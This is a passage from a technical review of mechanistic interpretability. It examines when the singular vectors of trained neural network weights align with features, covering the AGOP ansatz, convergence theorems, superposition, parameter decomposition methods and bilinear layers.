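The layer's right singular vectors now lie exactly along the two features, while the top eigenvector of the AGOP is about 17 degrees away from the first feature. So the singular vectors can match the features even when the ansatz fails, and agreement with the AGOP is not a test of whether they do.

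Sensitivity is also an imperfect measure of importance. Tansley and colleagues consider functions such as

$$f(x) = x_2 + 0.1\cos(100\,x_1).$$

Removing $x_1$ would change the output by at most 0.1, but the slope along $x_1$ reaches 10, and the squared slope averages about 50, compared with 1 for $x_2$. The AGOP ranks $x_1$ far above $x_2$ because it measures the effect of very small changes, not how much each input contributes.

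### Where the agreement comes from

The chain rule explains when the ansatz can hold. Let $q$ be the gradient of the output with respect to $Wx$, the result of multiplying by the layer's weights. Then $\nabla f(x) = W^\top q$, so

$$A = W^\top Q\, W, \qquad Q = \text{average of } q q^\top.$$

$Q$ describes how sensitive the rest of the network is to each direction in the layer's output. If the SVD of $W$ has modes $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, then

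$$v_i^\top A\, v_j = \sigma_i \sigma_j\; u_i^\top Q\, u_j.$$

The right singular vectors are eigenvectors of the AGOP exactly when $u_i^\top Q\, u_j = 0$ for every pair of different modes with nonzero singular values, which means the later layers must respond to each left singular vector separately. In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole and Mitliagkas (2024) traced the correlation in the ansatz to this kind of alignment between the left singular structure of the weights and the gradients at the layer's output. They proved that it arises in some high-dimensional settings. They also designed a training rule that greatly strengthens it, which implies that ordinary training does not fully produce it.

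A weaker version of the ansatz requires the two matrices to share eigenvectors but allows any relation between their eigenvalues. *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Nyström, 2026) tests this version by checking whether the matrices commute, that is, whether $A\,W^\top W = W^\top W A$. The function $\max(x_1,0) + \max(x_2,0)$ passes this test only because the identity commutes with every matrix, and it fails when the first term has the factor of 2.

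Nyström derived an exact formula that splits the mismatch in a layer's output space into four parts, which come from mismatch in the later layers, imbalance between adjacent layers, variation in the gradients between examples, and the switching of units. In his experiments, the first two parts largely cancelled in the middle layers of deeper trained networks, so two matrices can nearly share eigenvectors even though large sources of mismatch remain. In other experiments, the training error fell about a thousandfold, but the mismatch due to switching did not decrease. He concluded that alignment depends on the layer and on which modes one examines, and that training does not produce it everywhere.

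The factor $\sigma_i \sigma_j$ in the formula above also limits what the AGOP can reveal about weak modes. Any mismatch between the left singular vectors of two modes is multiplied by 50 in the AGOP if their singular values are 10 and 5, but by only 0.005 if they are 0.1 and 0.05. Good agreement between the two matrices is therefore mostly evidence about the strong modes.

*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports a large gap between weights and sensitivity in ReLU networks trained with polar updates, which, like Muon's, give every direction in the gradient an equal step. The target depended on only a few input directions. The subspace they span contained 83% to 90% of the AGOP's total but only 29% to 50% of the squared weights, so the networks were mostly sensitive to the right inputs even though at least half of their squared weight lay elsewhere. This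 rules out simple proportionality between the AGOP and the squared weights for these networks, but the experiment did not test other powers.

For some targets, the singular values do identify the right number of directions. Tansley and colleagues trained ReLU networks of two to five layers, with weight decay, on targets that depended on 5 of 20 input dimensions. The singular values of the first layer reflected this low-rank structure at every depth, and more accurately with 8,192 examples than with 2,048. Such results support interpreting the leading singular vectors as a group, but they do not establish that each vector in the group is a feature.

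### An exact relation at convergence

The ansatz began as an observation, but *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) derives an alternative to it that must hold if training with weight decay converges. This alternative applies to any weight matrix $W$ that affects the model only by multiplying an activation vector $h$, as the matrices in most standard layers do.

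Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$, $h_i$ the layer's input and $\delta_i$ the gradient of $\ell_i$ with respect to $W h_i$. If training minimises the average loss plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W \rVert_F^2$, it stops only where the gradient is zero:

$$\lambda W + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \delta_i h_i^\top = 0.$$

Multiplying by $W^\top$ on the left gives

$$\lambda W^\top W = -\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n (W^\top \delta_i)\, h_i^\top.$$

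By the chain rule, $W^\top \delta_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, $\nabla_h \ell_i$. Dividing by $\lambda$ completes the proof:

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda} \sum_{i=1}^n (\nabla_h \ell_i)\, h_i^\top.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $W$ in a similar way gives a formula for $WW^\top$, and so for the left singular vectors. The first equation also expresses $W$ as a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each training example, so every right singular vector with a nonzero singular value is a linear combination of the layer's activations on those examples.

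Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, using a weight decay of 0.0001. Once the networks converged, the two sides of the theorem generally matched more closely than the Gram matrix and the AGOP did. In deep linear networks, the two sides of the theorem had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 at every depth tested, with no exponent to adjust.

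They also constructed a dataset on which the ansatz fails almost completely. The target is

$$y = 0.02\,x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4,$$

and the input is $(1,1,0,0)$ in all but one in 100,000 cases. In the remaining cases, each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 at random. On the common input, the output is sensitive only to $x_1$ and $x_2$, so they dominate the AGOP. To fit the rare inputs, however, the network needs much larger weights on $x_3$ and $x_4$, because the coefficient of their product is 50 times larger. After a million steps of Adam on a two-layer network whose units square their inputs, the cosine similarity between $W^\top W$ and the AGOP was below 0.068. For the new theorem it was 0.994.

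The weights and the AGOP measure importance differently in this example. The largest singular values belong to the pair of inputs with the larger coefficient, even though those inputs have no effect in nearly all of the data. An analyst who ranked features by singular value would therefore put the rarely used pair first.

The theorem's better fit measures how close training is to converging, because the two sides are equal by algebra at an exact stopping point. A network that had converged after memorising random labels would satisfy the theorem equally well. The theorem also doesn't identify individual features, since it relates the Gram matrix to activations and loss gradients, either of which can mix several features.

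The theorem also requires weight decay, since $\lambda$ appears in the denominator, and nearly complete convergence. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the average gradient of the unpenalised loss has to equal $-0.0001\,W$. Solving the first equation for $W$ divides the gradient by $\lambda$, so a leftover gradient of that size produces an error as large as $W$ itself. Consistent with this, Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the correlation stayed low for most of training and then rose sharply to nearly 1. So the AGOP can be a better guide than the weights to a network that is still learning.

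### Waves in modular addition

Features are easier to check when the structure of a task is known. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained networks on modular addition, one of the tasks in Yunis's grokking experiments. Each input consisted of two one-hot vectors, one for each number. After training, the first layer's Gram matrix contained circulant blocks, in which every row is the row above shifted by one place. The Gram matrix was also highly correlated with the AGOP.

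All circulant matrices of a given size share the same singular subspaces. Each subspace is spanned by a sine wave and a cosine wave of one frequency. Networks are known to use these waves for this task, so in this case the singular subspaces of the circulant blocks do match features of a nonlinear network. The individual vectors within each subspace are again undetermined.

The match also follows from the shift pattern, whatever numbers fill the matrix. Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with random circulant matrices, and kernel machines then learned the task easily. The random matrices gave the frequencies arbitrary strengths, so ranking the frequencies by singular value need not reflect anything the task requires. The learned matrices also did not have low rank, so looking only at the few largest modes could miss most of the waves.

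### Small starting weights can still select a direction

The AGOP with respect to the inputs depends only on the function and the data, but many sets of weights can compute the same function. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) examines which of these sets training reaches when a two-layer ReLU network learns a linear target $y = \beta\,\theta^\top x$, where $\theta$ is a unit vector. With two hidden units, an exact fit requires one unit to point along $\theta$ and the other along $-\theta$. With four or more units, there are infinitely many other exact fits.

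Some of them would badly mislead an analyst. Take $\beta = 1$ and $\theta = (1,0)$, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the unit vectors 60 degrees to either side of $\theta$. A pair of ReLU units can pass on a linear signal unchanged, because $\max(u^\top x, 0) - \max(-u^\top x, 0) = u^\top x$. A network with four units along $u_1$, $-u_1$, $u_2$ and $-u_2$, with output weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, therefore computes

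$$u_1^\top x + u_2^\top x = \theta^\top x, \qquad \text{with} \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top right singular vector is $(0,1)$, which is perpendicular to the only direction that affects the output. The fit is perfect, so every gradient is zero and gradient descent without weight decay would never leave this solution.

Tsikouras and colleagues proved that training avoids such solutions if it starts from small enough weights. For Gaussian inputs, stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time brings every hidden unit close to $\theta$ or $-\theta$ and fits the target as accurately as desired, even without weight decay. While the output is still negligible, the target pulls each unit along $\theta$ or $-\theta$, depending on the sign of the unit's output weight. The strength of this pull does not depend on the unit's direction. The component along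 $\theta$ and the output weight then amplify each other, as in a linear network, while the perpendicular component stays near its small starting size.

The first layer ends close to a rank-one matrix whose right singular vector is $\theta$, the input direction determined by the task. Its left singular vector gives each hidden unit's relative contribution, which depends largely on the random starting weights, because units that started larger or better aligned still contribute more at the end. The proof covers only a linear target, which has just one direction to find.

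### A matrix shared by several pathways

Nonlinear targets can require different computations for different inputs. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses such cases with gated linear networks, which are linear networks with gates that turn units or connections on or off for each example. A ReLU unit works similarly, because $\max(w^\top x, 0)$ equals $w^\top x$ when the unit is on and zero when it is off. But the researcher sets a gated network's gates in advance for every example, so, unlike a ReLU unit's, they don't change as the weights change.

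A pathway is a route from input to output through the network's matrices. If $g_p$ is 1 when pathway $p$ is open and 0 when it is closed, training depends on the data through the correlation matrices

$$\Sigma_{yx}(p) = \text{average of } g_p\, y\, x^\top$$

and similar matrices for the inputs. Each pathway thus learns like a linear network with its own dataset. If these matrices share singular vectors in the right way and the weights start aligned with them, every singular mode follows its own simple equation, as in an ordinary linear network. A matrix that belongs to several pathways receives the sum of their gradients.

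The exclusive-or task shows what this means for an SVD. The inputs are the four points $(\pm1, \pm1)$, and the target is $y = x_1 x_2$. Across all four points, neither input is correlated with the target, so a linear network learns nothing. Saxe and colleagues gave each point its own pathway, so each pathway had one clear mode, in the direction of its point. The predicted learning curve closely matched those of ReLU networks with 128 hidden units and small starting weights. These networks developed four types of hidden unit.

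If the four types are equally strong, their weights are proportional to the rows of

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are equal, so the SVD of the whole layer has no preferred directions, even though every pathway does. More generally, if each hidden unit belongs to one pathway, and $W_{(p)}$ contains the rows for pathway $p$, then

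$$W^\top W = \sum_p W_{(p)}^\top W_{(p)}.$$

The singular vectors of the whole layer match those of its pathways only if the pathways all have the same singular vectors. An analyst who knew which units switch on together could separately decompose the rows for each group of units.

Singular values are also harder to interpret when pathways share a matrix. Saxe and colleagues trained a gated network with seven groups of inputs and seven groups of outputs, all connected through one hidden matrix. Each input matrix was used only by the pathways from its own group, while the hidden matrix was used by all of them. For the same mode, the singular values of the hidden matrix grew to about $\sqrt7 \approx 2.6$ times those of the input and output matrices. The difference reflects how many pathways used the matrix, not how important the mode was.

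### Units that respond in several contexts

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) looked for gated networks that reproduce the training of ReLU networks. Such a gated network always exists, because each ReLU unit can be given its own gate that switches on and off with it, but it is useful only if the gates form few distinct patterns.

In one task, they added a third input to exclusive-or that separates the two classes by a margin of $2\Delta$, so a linear boundary can solve it. They compared a gated network with two pathways, which uses the new input, and one with four, which uses the exclusive-or structure. The ReLU network always behaved like whichever gated network learned faster. The switch happened at $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$, so for smaller margins the ReLU network learned a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one would have worked. Both solutions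 fit the data, and the speed of learning determined which set of directions appeared in the weights.

Their main task resembled the one with the canary and the salmon. The network received an object and one of three contexts, and had to list the object's properties. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one. Jarvis and colleagues found that the ReLU network behaved like a gated network with one pathway that was always open and three that were each open in two of the three contexts. They found no separate group of hidden units for each context. With up to five contexts, each pathway that wasn't always open was open in all but one context.

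Jarvis and colleagues call this structured mixed selectivity, meaning that each unit responds in several contexts but the combinations follow a regular pattern. They argue, partly by proof and partly by simulation, that this arrangement is the only one that matches the network's loss curve, and that it learns faster than any alternative a ReLU layer could implement. A pathway that is open in more contexts receives more data and so learns sooner.

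This makes the modes harder to interpret. Each of the three pathways produces outputs for properties that do not apply in the current context, and other pathways learn to cancel these errors. So even the SVD of a single pathway would give modes for part of a computation rather than for a property in a context. An SVD of the whole layer would combine the modes of all four pathways.

When Jarvis and colleagues added a second hidden layer, the weights aligned with the singular vectors of the data at different times across 100 runs, and not every run learned the best features. The approach also becomes less useful as the number of gate patterns grows, because a network with thousands of pathways is no easier to understand than one with thousands of units.

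### The first steps of training

Other theories describe how directions first appear in the weights. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, analysed networks trained one layer at a time from very small weights. Early in training, each hidden unit drifts along the average of $y z$, where $z$ is the layer's input and $y$ the target. The unit's weights are also repeatedly multiplied by the matrix

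$$C = \text{average of } y\, z z^\top,$$

which strengthens the eigenvectors of $C$ with large positive or negative eigenvalues. For exclusive-or, the average of $yz$ is zero and

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the directions of the four types of hidden unit. Their eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so neither direction has an advantage.

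Dandi and colleagues found that each unit combines these eigenvectors in random proportions set by its starting weights. In a wide layer, the randomness averages out of $W^\top W$, so the leading right singular vectors should be close to the eigenvectors of $C$ if the corresponding eigenvalues differ in size. The left singular vectors remain largely random, as they are in the network that learns a linear target.

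Most networks start from larger weights, whose singular values fill a broad band. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, studied how the first two steps of gradient descent change such a layer. They kept the output weights $a$ fixed at random values and let the numbers of inputs, hidden units and examples grow together. As earlier work had found, the first step adds nearly a rank-one matrix,

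$$W_1 \approx W_0 + c\,\eta_1\, a\,\hat\beta^\top, \qquad \hat\beta = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i,$$

where $W_0$ contains the starting weights, $\eta_1$ is the step size and $c$ depends on the nonlinear function. If the step is large enough, this produces one singular value outside the random band, called a spike, with a right singular vector close to $\hat\beta$.

The vector $\hat\beta$ estimates the linear part of the target. If the target depends on two features with equally strong linear parts, the spike points along their sum and has a cosine similarity of at most 0.71 with either feature. If a feature affects the target only nonlinearly, the first step doesn't learn it.

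A second step can add more spikes. Moniri and Hassani wrote the two step sizes as $N^{\alpha_1}$ and $N^{\alpha_2}$, up to constant factors, where $N$ is the number of hidden units and both exponents are below 1/2. The second step can then add up to

$$\left\lfloor \frac{\alpha_2}{1/2 - \alpha_1} \right\rfloor$$

new directions, where the brackets mean rounding down. With both exponents at 0.2, it adds none. With $\alpha_1 = 0.3$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.4$, it can add two.

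A new direction can match a purely nonlinear feature better than chance if the second step reuses the first batch, but not if it uses fresh examples. After the first step, the network has partly memorised the first batch's targets, so reusing that batch introduces higher powers of the targets into the second gradient. These powers can have a linear part even when the targets themselves do not.

Moniri and Hassani demonstrated this with the target $y = t^3 - 3t$, where $t$ is the input's component along one hidden direction. For Gaussian inputs, this function has no linear part. They used 40,000 examples, 14,000 inputs and 20,000 hidden units. After two steps on the same batch, two singular values lay outside the random band. The second singular vector aligned with the true direction, but the top singular vector was still close to $\hat\beta$, which for this target reflects only chance correlations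 in the training sample.

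## What happens when features overlap or outnumber dimensions?

A matrix's singular vectors are perpendicular, and its rank limits their number. If a network stores its features along overlapping directions, the singular vectors can't match all of them. The results so far concern which weights training reaches, but this limit holds for any training algorithm, even one that reaches ideal weights.

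### Two features 60 degrees apart

Suppose a layer reads two features along the unit vectors $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (1/2, \sqrt3/2)$, which are 60 degrees apart. It writes them with equal strength to two perpendicular outputs, $e_1$ and $e_2$:

$$W = e_1 a_1^\top + e_2 a_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1/2 & \sqrt3/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WW^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

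The squared singular values are 1.5 and 0.5. The top right singular vector bisects the angle between the two features, 30 degrees from each, and the second lies along their difference, $a_1 - a_2$. The first singular value is about 1.7 times the second, although the features are equally strong.

For two such features at any angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees, the squared singular values are $1 \pm \cos\theta$, and the top singular vector is still the bisector. Even at 89 degrees, it is 44.5 degrees from both features, so equally strong features can be nearly perpendicular and still not match the singular vectors. The match improves when one feature is stronger. If the first feature is three times as strong as the second and the angle is again 60 degrees, the top singular vector is only 3 degrees from the first feature. The second singular vector must be perpendicular to the top one, so it is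 33 degrees from the weaker feature.

An analyst can still trust the plane that the singular vectors span without trusting either vector. In a layer with 768 inputs, the two right singular vectors of such a matrix would span exactly the plane that contains $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the layer would ignore every direction perpendicular to it. Noise in the weights barely changes the plane as long as the noise is small compared with the second singular value. That value falls to 0.12 when the features are 10 degrees apart, so noise can more easily hide the plane of two very similar features.

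### More features than dimensions

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a given kind can recover each one to a given accuracy. Such recovery is possible because most features are absent from most inputs. For example, a network can store two nonnegative features in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. If at most one is present, $\max(h, 0)$ returns $f_1$ and $\max(-h, 0)$ returns $f_2$. Errors occur only when both are present, which becomes rarer as the features become sparser. If the features are independent and equally variable, a linear decoder can explain only half the variance of each. The matrix that stores the two features, $(1\;\; {-1})$, has only one singular mode.

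Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron may respond to several features even without superposition, when perpendicular feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons. An SVD can undo such a rotation if the features differ in strength, but it can't separate features in superposition.

A standard toy model, which Elhage and other researchers introduced in 2022, compresses a sparse input $x$ to $Wx$ and reconstructs it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. With five features and two hidden dimensions, the columns of $W$ can form a regular pentagon, with one column for each feature. If each column has length 1, then

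$$WW^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden singular vectors are undetermined because the singular values are equal. The subspace they span no longer helps identify the features either, since the five features span the whole hidden space.

### Pieces that need not be perpendicular

Parameter decomposition keeps the idea of splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces but drops the requirement that they be perpendicular:

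$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top, \qquad \text{where } C \text{ may exceed the rank of } W.$$

Infinitely many sums of this kind give the same matrix, so the method needs further criteria. The network should need as few pieces as possible on each input, and removing the others should not change its output.

A reversed version of the 60-degree example shows how these criteria can select features. Let $M = a_1 e_1^\top + a_2 e_2^\top$. This layer reads two features from perpendicular input directions and writes them to overlapping output directions. If only the first feature is present, the output is $a_1$. The first term produces all of it, so removing the second term changes nothing. Both SVD modes are needed to produce the same output, and deleting the weaker one causes a change half as long as the output itself.

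The preferred pieces depend on the data as well as the weights. If the two features always occurred together in equal amounts, every input would be a multiple of $(1, 1)$. The top singular mode alone would produce the whole output, while a decomposition into $a_1 e_1^\top$ and $a_2 e_2^\top$ would need both pieces, so the same criteria would favour the SVD.

Whether a piece is safe to delete also depends on the rest of the network. In the original example, the piece $e_2 a_2^\top$ adds 0.5 to the second output even when only the first feature is present, because $a_1$ and $a_2$ overlap. If a later ReLU unit has a threshold above 0.5, it removes this contribution, so the piece is safe to delete for that input. The main versions of the method therefore judge pieces by their effect on the network's final output.

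### Recovering known features in toy models

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component is a full set of weights for the network. On each input, the method uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, keeps the top $k$, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. Other loss terms train the components to add up to the original weights and to have low rank.

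Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to the toy model of superposition, where each column of $W$ serves one feature. The average cosine similarity between a true column and its closest recovered column was 0.998 for five features in two dimensions and 0.996 for 40 features in ten. The recovered columns were about 11% too short in the first case and 7% in the second. They note that an SVD couldn't recover these columns, because it returns at most two modes in the first case and ten in the second.

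Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper by using rank-one pieces from the start. They train small networks to predict each piece's causal importance $g_c(x)$, a number between 0 and 1, and replace the weight matrix with

$$\sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad m_c \text{ drawn at random between } g_c(x) \text{ and } 1.$$

A piece with importance 1 keeps its full strength, while a piece with importance 0 gets a random strength between zero and full. Training keeps the output close to the original and pushes the importances towards zero. The random strengths prevent a trivial solution in which the method creates a separate piece for every training input and switches off all the rest. The pieces meant to be off would often be partly on, which would make the output wrong.

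The recovered columns had a similarity of 1.000 with the true ones in both toy models, and their lengths were correct to within about 1%. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then inserted an identity matrix between the two layers of the five-feature model. The matrix has rank two, and the method split it into only two pieces. The network needs both pieces on almost every input, so only their sum is meaningful, and their individual directions are as arbitrary as the singular vectors of the identity.

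The correct decomposition is not always obvious, even in a toy model. Both papers decompose a network that uses 50 neurons to approximate $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs. Both methods split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 pieces, one per input. For the matrix leading out of the neurons, the attribution-based method found about one component per input, but the stochastic method found 50 pieces that work together as a single block. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey had not known which result to expect. They think the stochastic result is correct and blame the other on a poor choice of $k$. However, the stochastic method also split the block into about 100 pieces when they set the penalty on importance too high.

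Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, compared the stochastic method with an SVD. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy the token that followed it. The stochastic method found one piece in each query and key matrix and in the first value matrix, and 11 in the second value matrix. For the SVD, they compared the weakest remaining mode in each matrix, deleted the one whose removal did the least damage, and repeated the process. The stochastic method matched the model's output with fewer pieces than the SVD. Part of its advantage may come from the deletion rule, which assumes that small singular values matter least within each matrix. The stochastic decomposition also did not fully reproduce the model's internal computation, since its first-layer attention pattern differed noticeably from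 the original.

### Decomposing a whole language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied an adversarial version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This version removes unimportant pieces at random, but it also searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most, and trains the decomposition to reduce that change. It also penalises pieces that the model uses often, to discourage a single piece from combining several unrelated functions.

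The paper compares its method to an SVD that allows more pieces than the rank and groups parts of a matrix by their effects on the rest of the network. The method had 38,912 rank-one pieces available for the model's 24 attention and feed-forward matrices. Only 9,972 had an average importance above one in a million, and the model used about 205 of these at each token position. A complete SVD of the same matrices would have up to 18,432 modes, so the pieces in use did not outnumber the modes overall. The query matrix in the second layer could have up to 768 singular modes, but the model used only 15 of its pieces.

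Bushnaq and colleagues tested how well the model predicts text with different pieces switched on. They also report how much of the original pretraining compute would give a model with the same loss:

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Equivalent pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
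| Only pieces with nonzero importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The important pieces therefore capture much of the model's behaviour but leave out enough to make it a considerably weaker language model. The decomposition also holds up only under a limited search for removals that harm the model. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces are essential to the model. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement, because the search can exploit small interference between circuits that the model hardly uses.

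Deleting individual pieces gives more specific evidence. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece together direct attention to recent tokens. Deleting this query piece greatly reduced that attention, and deleting any other query piece in the layer had no comparable effect. Removing the pair's contribution to the attention scores eliminated the behaviour in every head that had shown it moderately or strongly. An analyst who decomposed each head separately would have to reconstruct this shared mechanism from several SVDs.

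Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduced the computation needed by decomposing only the parts of a model that process chosen inputs. They left everything else in one unrestricted remainder for each matrix. With about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition, they found 1,638 pieces that the same four-layer model uses for CSS, the language for styling web pages. With only these pieces, the model still predicted CSS much as before but failed on other languages.

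They then studied a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They chose two pairs of pieces, each made up of one piece specific to the numpy phrase and one specific to the pandas phrase, and swapped the output directions within each pair. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions for most other text hardly changed. The decomposition was not trained to allow such swaps, so this is strong causal evidence that these pieces link the phrases to their completions. But the evidence covers only two short memorised phrases, and Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that their method can miss mechanisms that duplicate one another.

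### Using activations to choose the pieces

In a post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the developers of the adversarial version called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" to apply at scale. Later experiments by Cao and colleagues give reason for caution. They compared the adversarial version with their own, which learns its pieces together with a sparse dictionary of activations. Each dictionary entry switches one piece on or off, and the pieces that are on must reproduce the output of the matrix itself:

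$$Wx \approx \sum_c g_c\,(v_c^\top x)\,u_c, \qquad g_c = 0 \text{ or } 1.$$

They tested whether each piece responds to a coherent kind of text. A language model saw four examples that activated one piece and a fifth taken from another piece's examples, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Activation-grounded version | Adversarial version |
|---|---|---|
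| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

They also deleted the pieces most closely tied to a chosen activation feature in Qwen-3-8B, and measured selectivity by how much that feature changed relative to others. With their own method, the deletion was 6.7 times as selective as deleting random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method.

Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each model, so their results do not show how the adversarial method would perform on a complete large model. The two methods also have different goals. Cao and colleagues do not require the pieces to add up to the weights or inactive pieces to be removable in any combination, because these requirements had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. Their pieces are easier to interpret and edit, but they need not be parts of the original matrix in the strict sense.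 Their method also uses activations, so unlike the SVD, it depends on data.

### Bilinear layers and their eigenvectors

Another approach is to choose a nonlinear layer that permits an exact decomposition. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study layers that multiply two linear functions of the input. If $w_a$ and $v_a$ are the two weight vectors of hidden unit $a$, the unit's value is $(w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x)$. The output along any chosen direction is a weighted sum of these products, with weights $p_a$, so it equals

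$$x^\top Q\, x, \qquad Q = \frac12 \sum_a p_a \big(w_a v_a^\top + v_a w_a^\top\big).$$

$Q$ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and

$$x^\top Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i^\top x)^2.$$

This decomposition is exact for every input, and its eigenvectors don't interact with one another. An SVD of either weight matrix would not account for the multiplication. If the analyst has no output direction in mind, Pearce and colleagues suggest finding one by applying an SVD to the array of all the $Q$ matrices.

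In an image classifier trained on handwritten digits, the top eigenvectors looked like strokes or whole digits, and keeping only a handful of them reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. When the model was trained without added noise, the eigenvectors showed isolated pixels instead, a sign of overfitting.

Pearce and colleagues also trained a model on a task with a known rule, which was to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and its eigenvector computed the required similarity. The squared term suits this rule because it gives the same result for $q_i^\top x$ and $-q_i^\top x$.

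The eigenvectors account for the layer's nonlinearity but can still mix overlapping features. If the output is $(a_1^\top x)^2 + (a_2^\top x)^2$, with the same two features 60 degrees apart, then $Q = a_1 a_1^\top + a_2 a_2^\top$. Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, and its top eigenvector is again the bisector. Different output directions can have different eigenvectors, so the layer can yield more directions than it has inputs, but the eigenvectors for any one output must be perpendicular. The exact method also applies only to bilinear layers. Many language models use a gated layer called SwiGLU, which passes one of the two linear functions through a nonlinear function before multiplying them.

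### Does gradient descent write mechanisms into the weights?

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that gradient descent "etches" a network's mechanisms into its weights, so the weights are a natural place to look for them. Christensen and Smith argue that researchers should look there if gradient descent writes mechanisms directly into the weights.

Plain gradient descent adds rank-one pieces to a fully connected layer's starting weights, usually far more than the matrix has dimensions, because the layer's gradient on one example has rank one. But each piece corresponds to a training example, not a mechanism. If the example shows a red ball, the piece's input direction contains redness, roundness and everything else in the picture. The updates can be regrouped into a smaller set of pieces in many ways, all with the same sum, so the sum doesn't determine which set to choose.

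Gradient descent also produces structure in the weights that is not a mechanism. In the experiments on learning the identity function, label noise gave a layer clearly ranked singular values that were not necessary for the network's function. In Anthropic's one-layer transformer, the largest connection from one token made the model's predictions worse. The argument is a good reason to examine weights, but it supports using an SVD as much as using parameter decomposition.

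If a trained model had one definite set of pieces, separate decompositions of its weights should recover the same set. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the adversarial method on the same language model with different random seeds and matched each piece to its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the input directions and 0.48 for the output directions, compared with about 0.13 before the decompositions had been trained. For whole pieces it was 0.28. These similarities are well above chance but far from full agreement. Imperfect optimization may explain the differences, but Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest that there may be many equally good decompositions and no single true one. Agreement was much stronger in the targeted experiment on the numpy and pandas phrases, especially for the input directions.

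An SVD is far more reproducible, because only ties between singular values can leave it undetermined. The theory of linear networks also gives it some support, but none of the theorems discussed so far shows that gradient descent produces the pieces that parameter decomposition is meant to find. The case for those pieces depends on causal tests, such as the swapped completions, and on whether removability and sparse use are the right criteria for a mechanism.

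## Why would an attention head's singular vectors match features?

An attention head computes its scores from the product $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$, with nothing nonlinear between the two matrices. Every score is therefore exactly a sum of contributions from the singular modes of $\Omega$, but those modes need not be features. Franco and colleagues asked when training would make them align with features. They built a small model in which every feature is known, proved what its best weights look like, and then tested a consequence of alignment in two language models.

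### An autoencoder with one attention head

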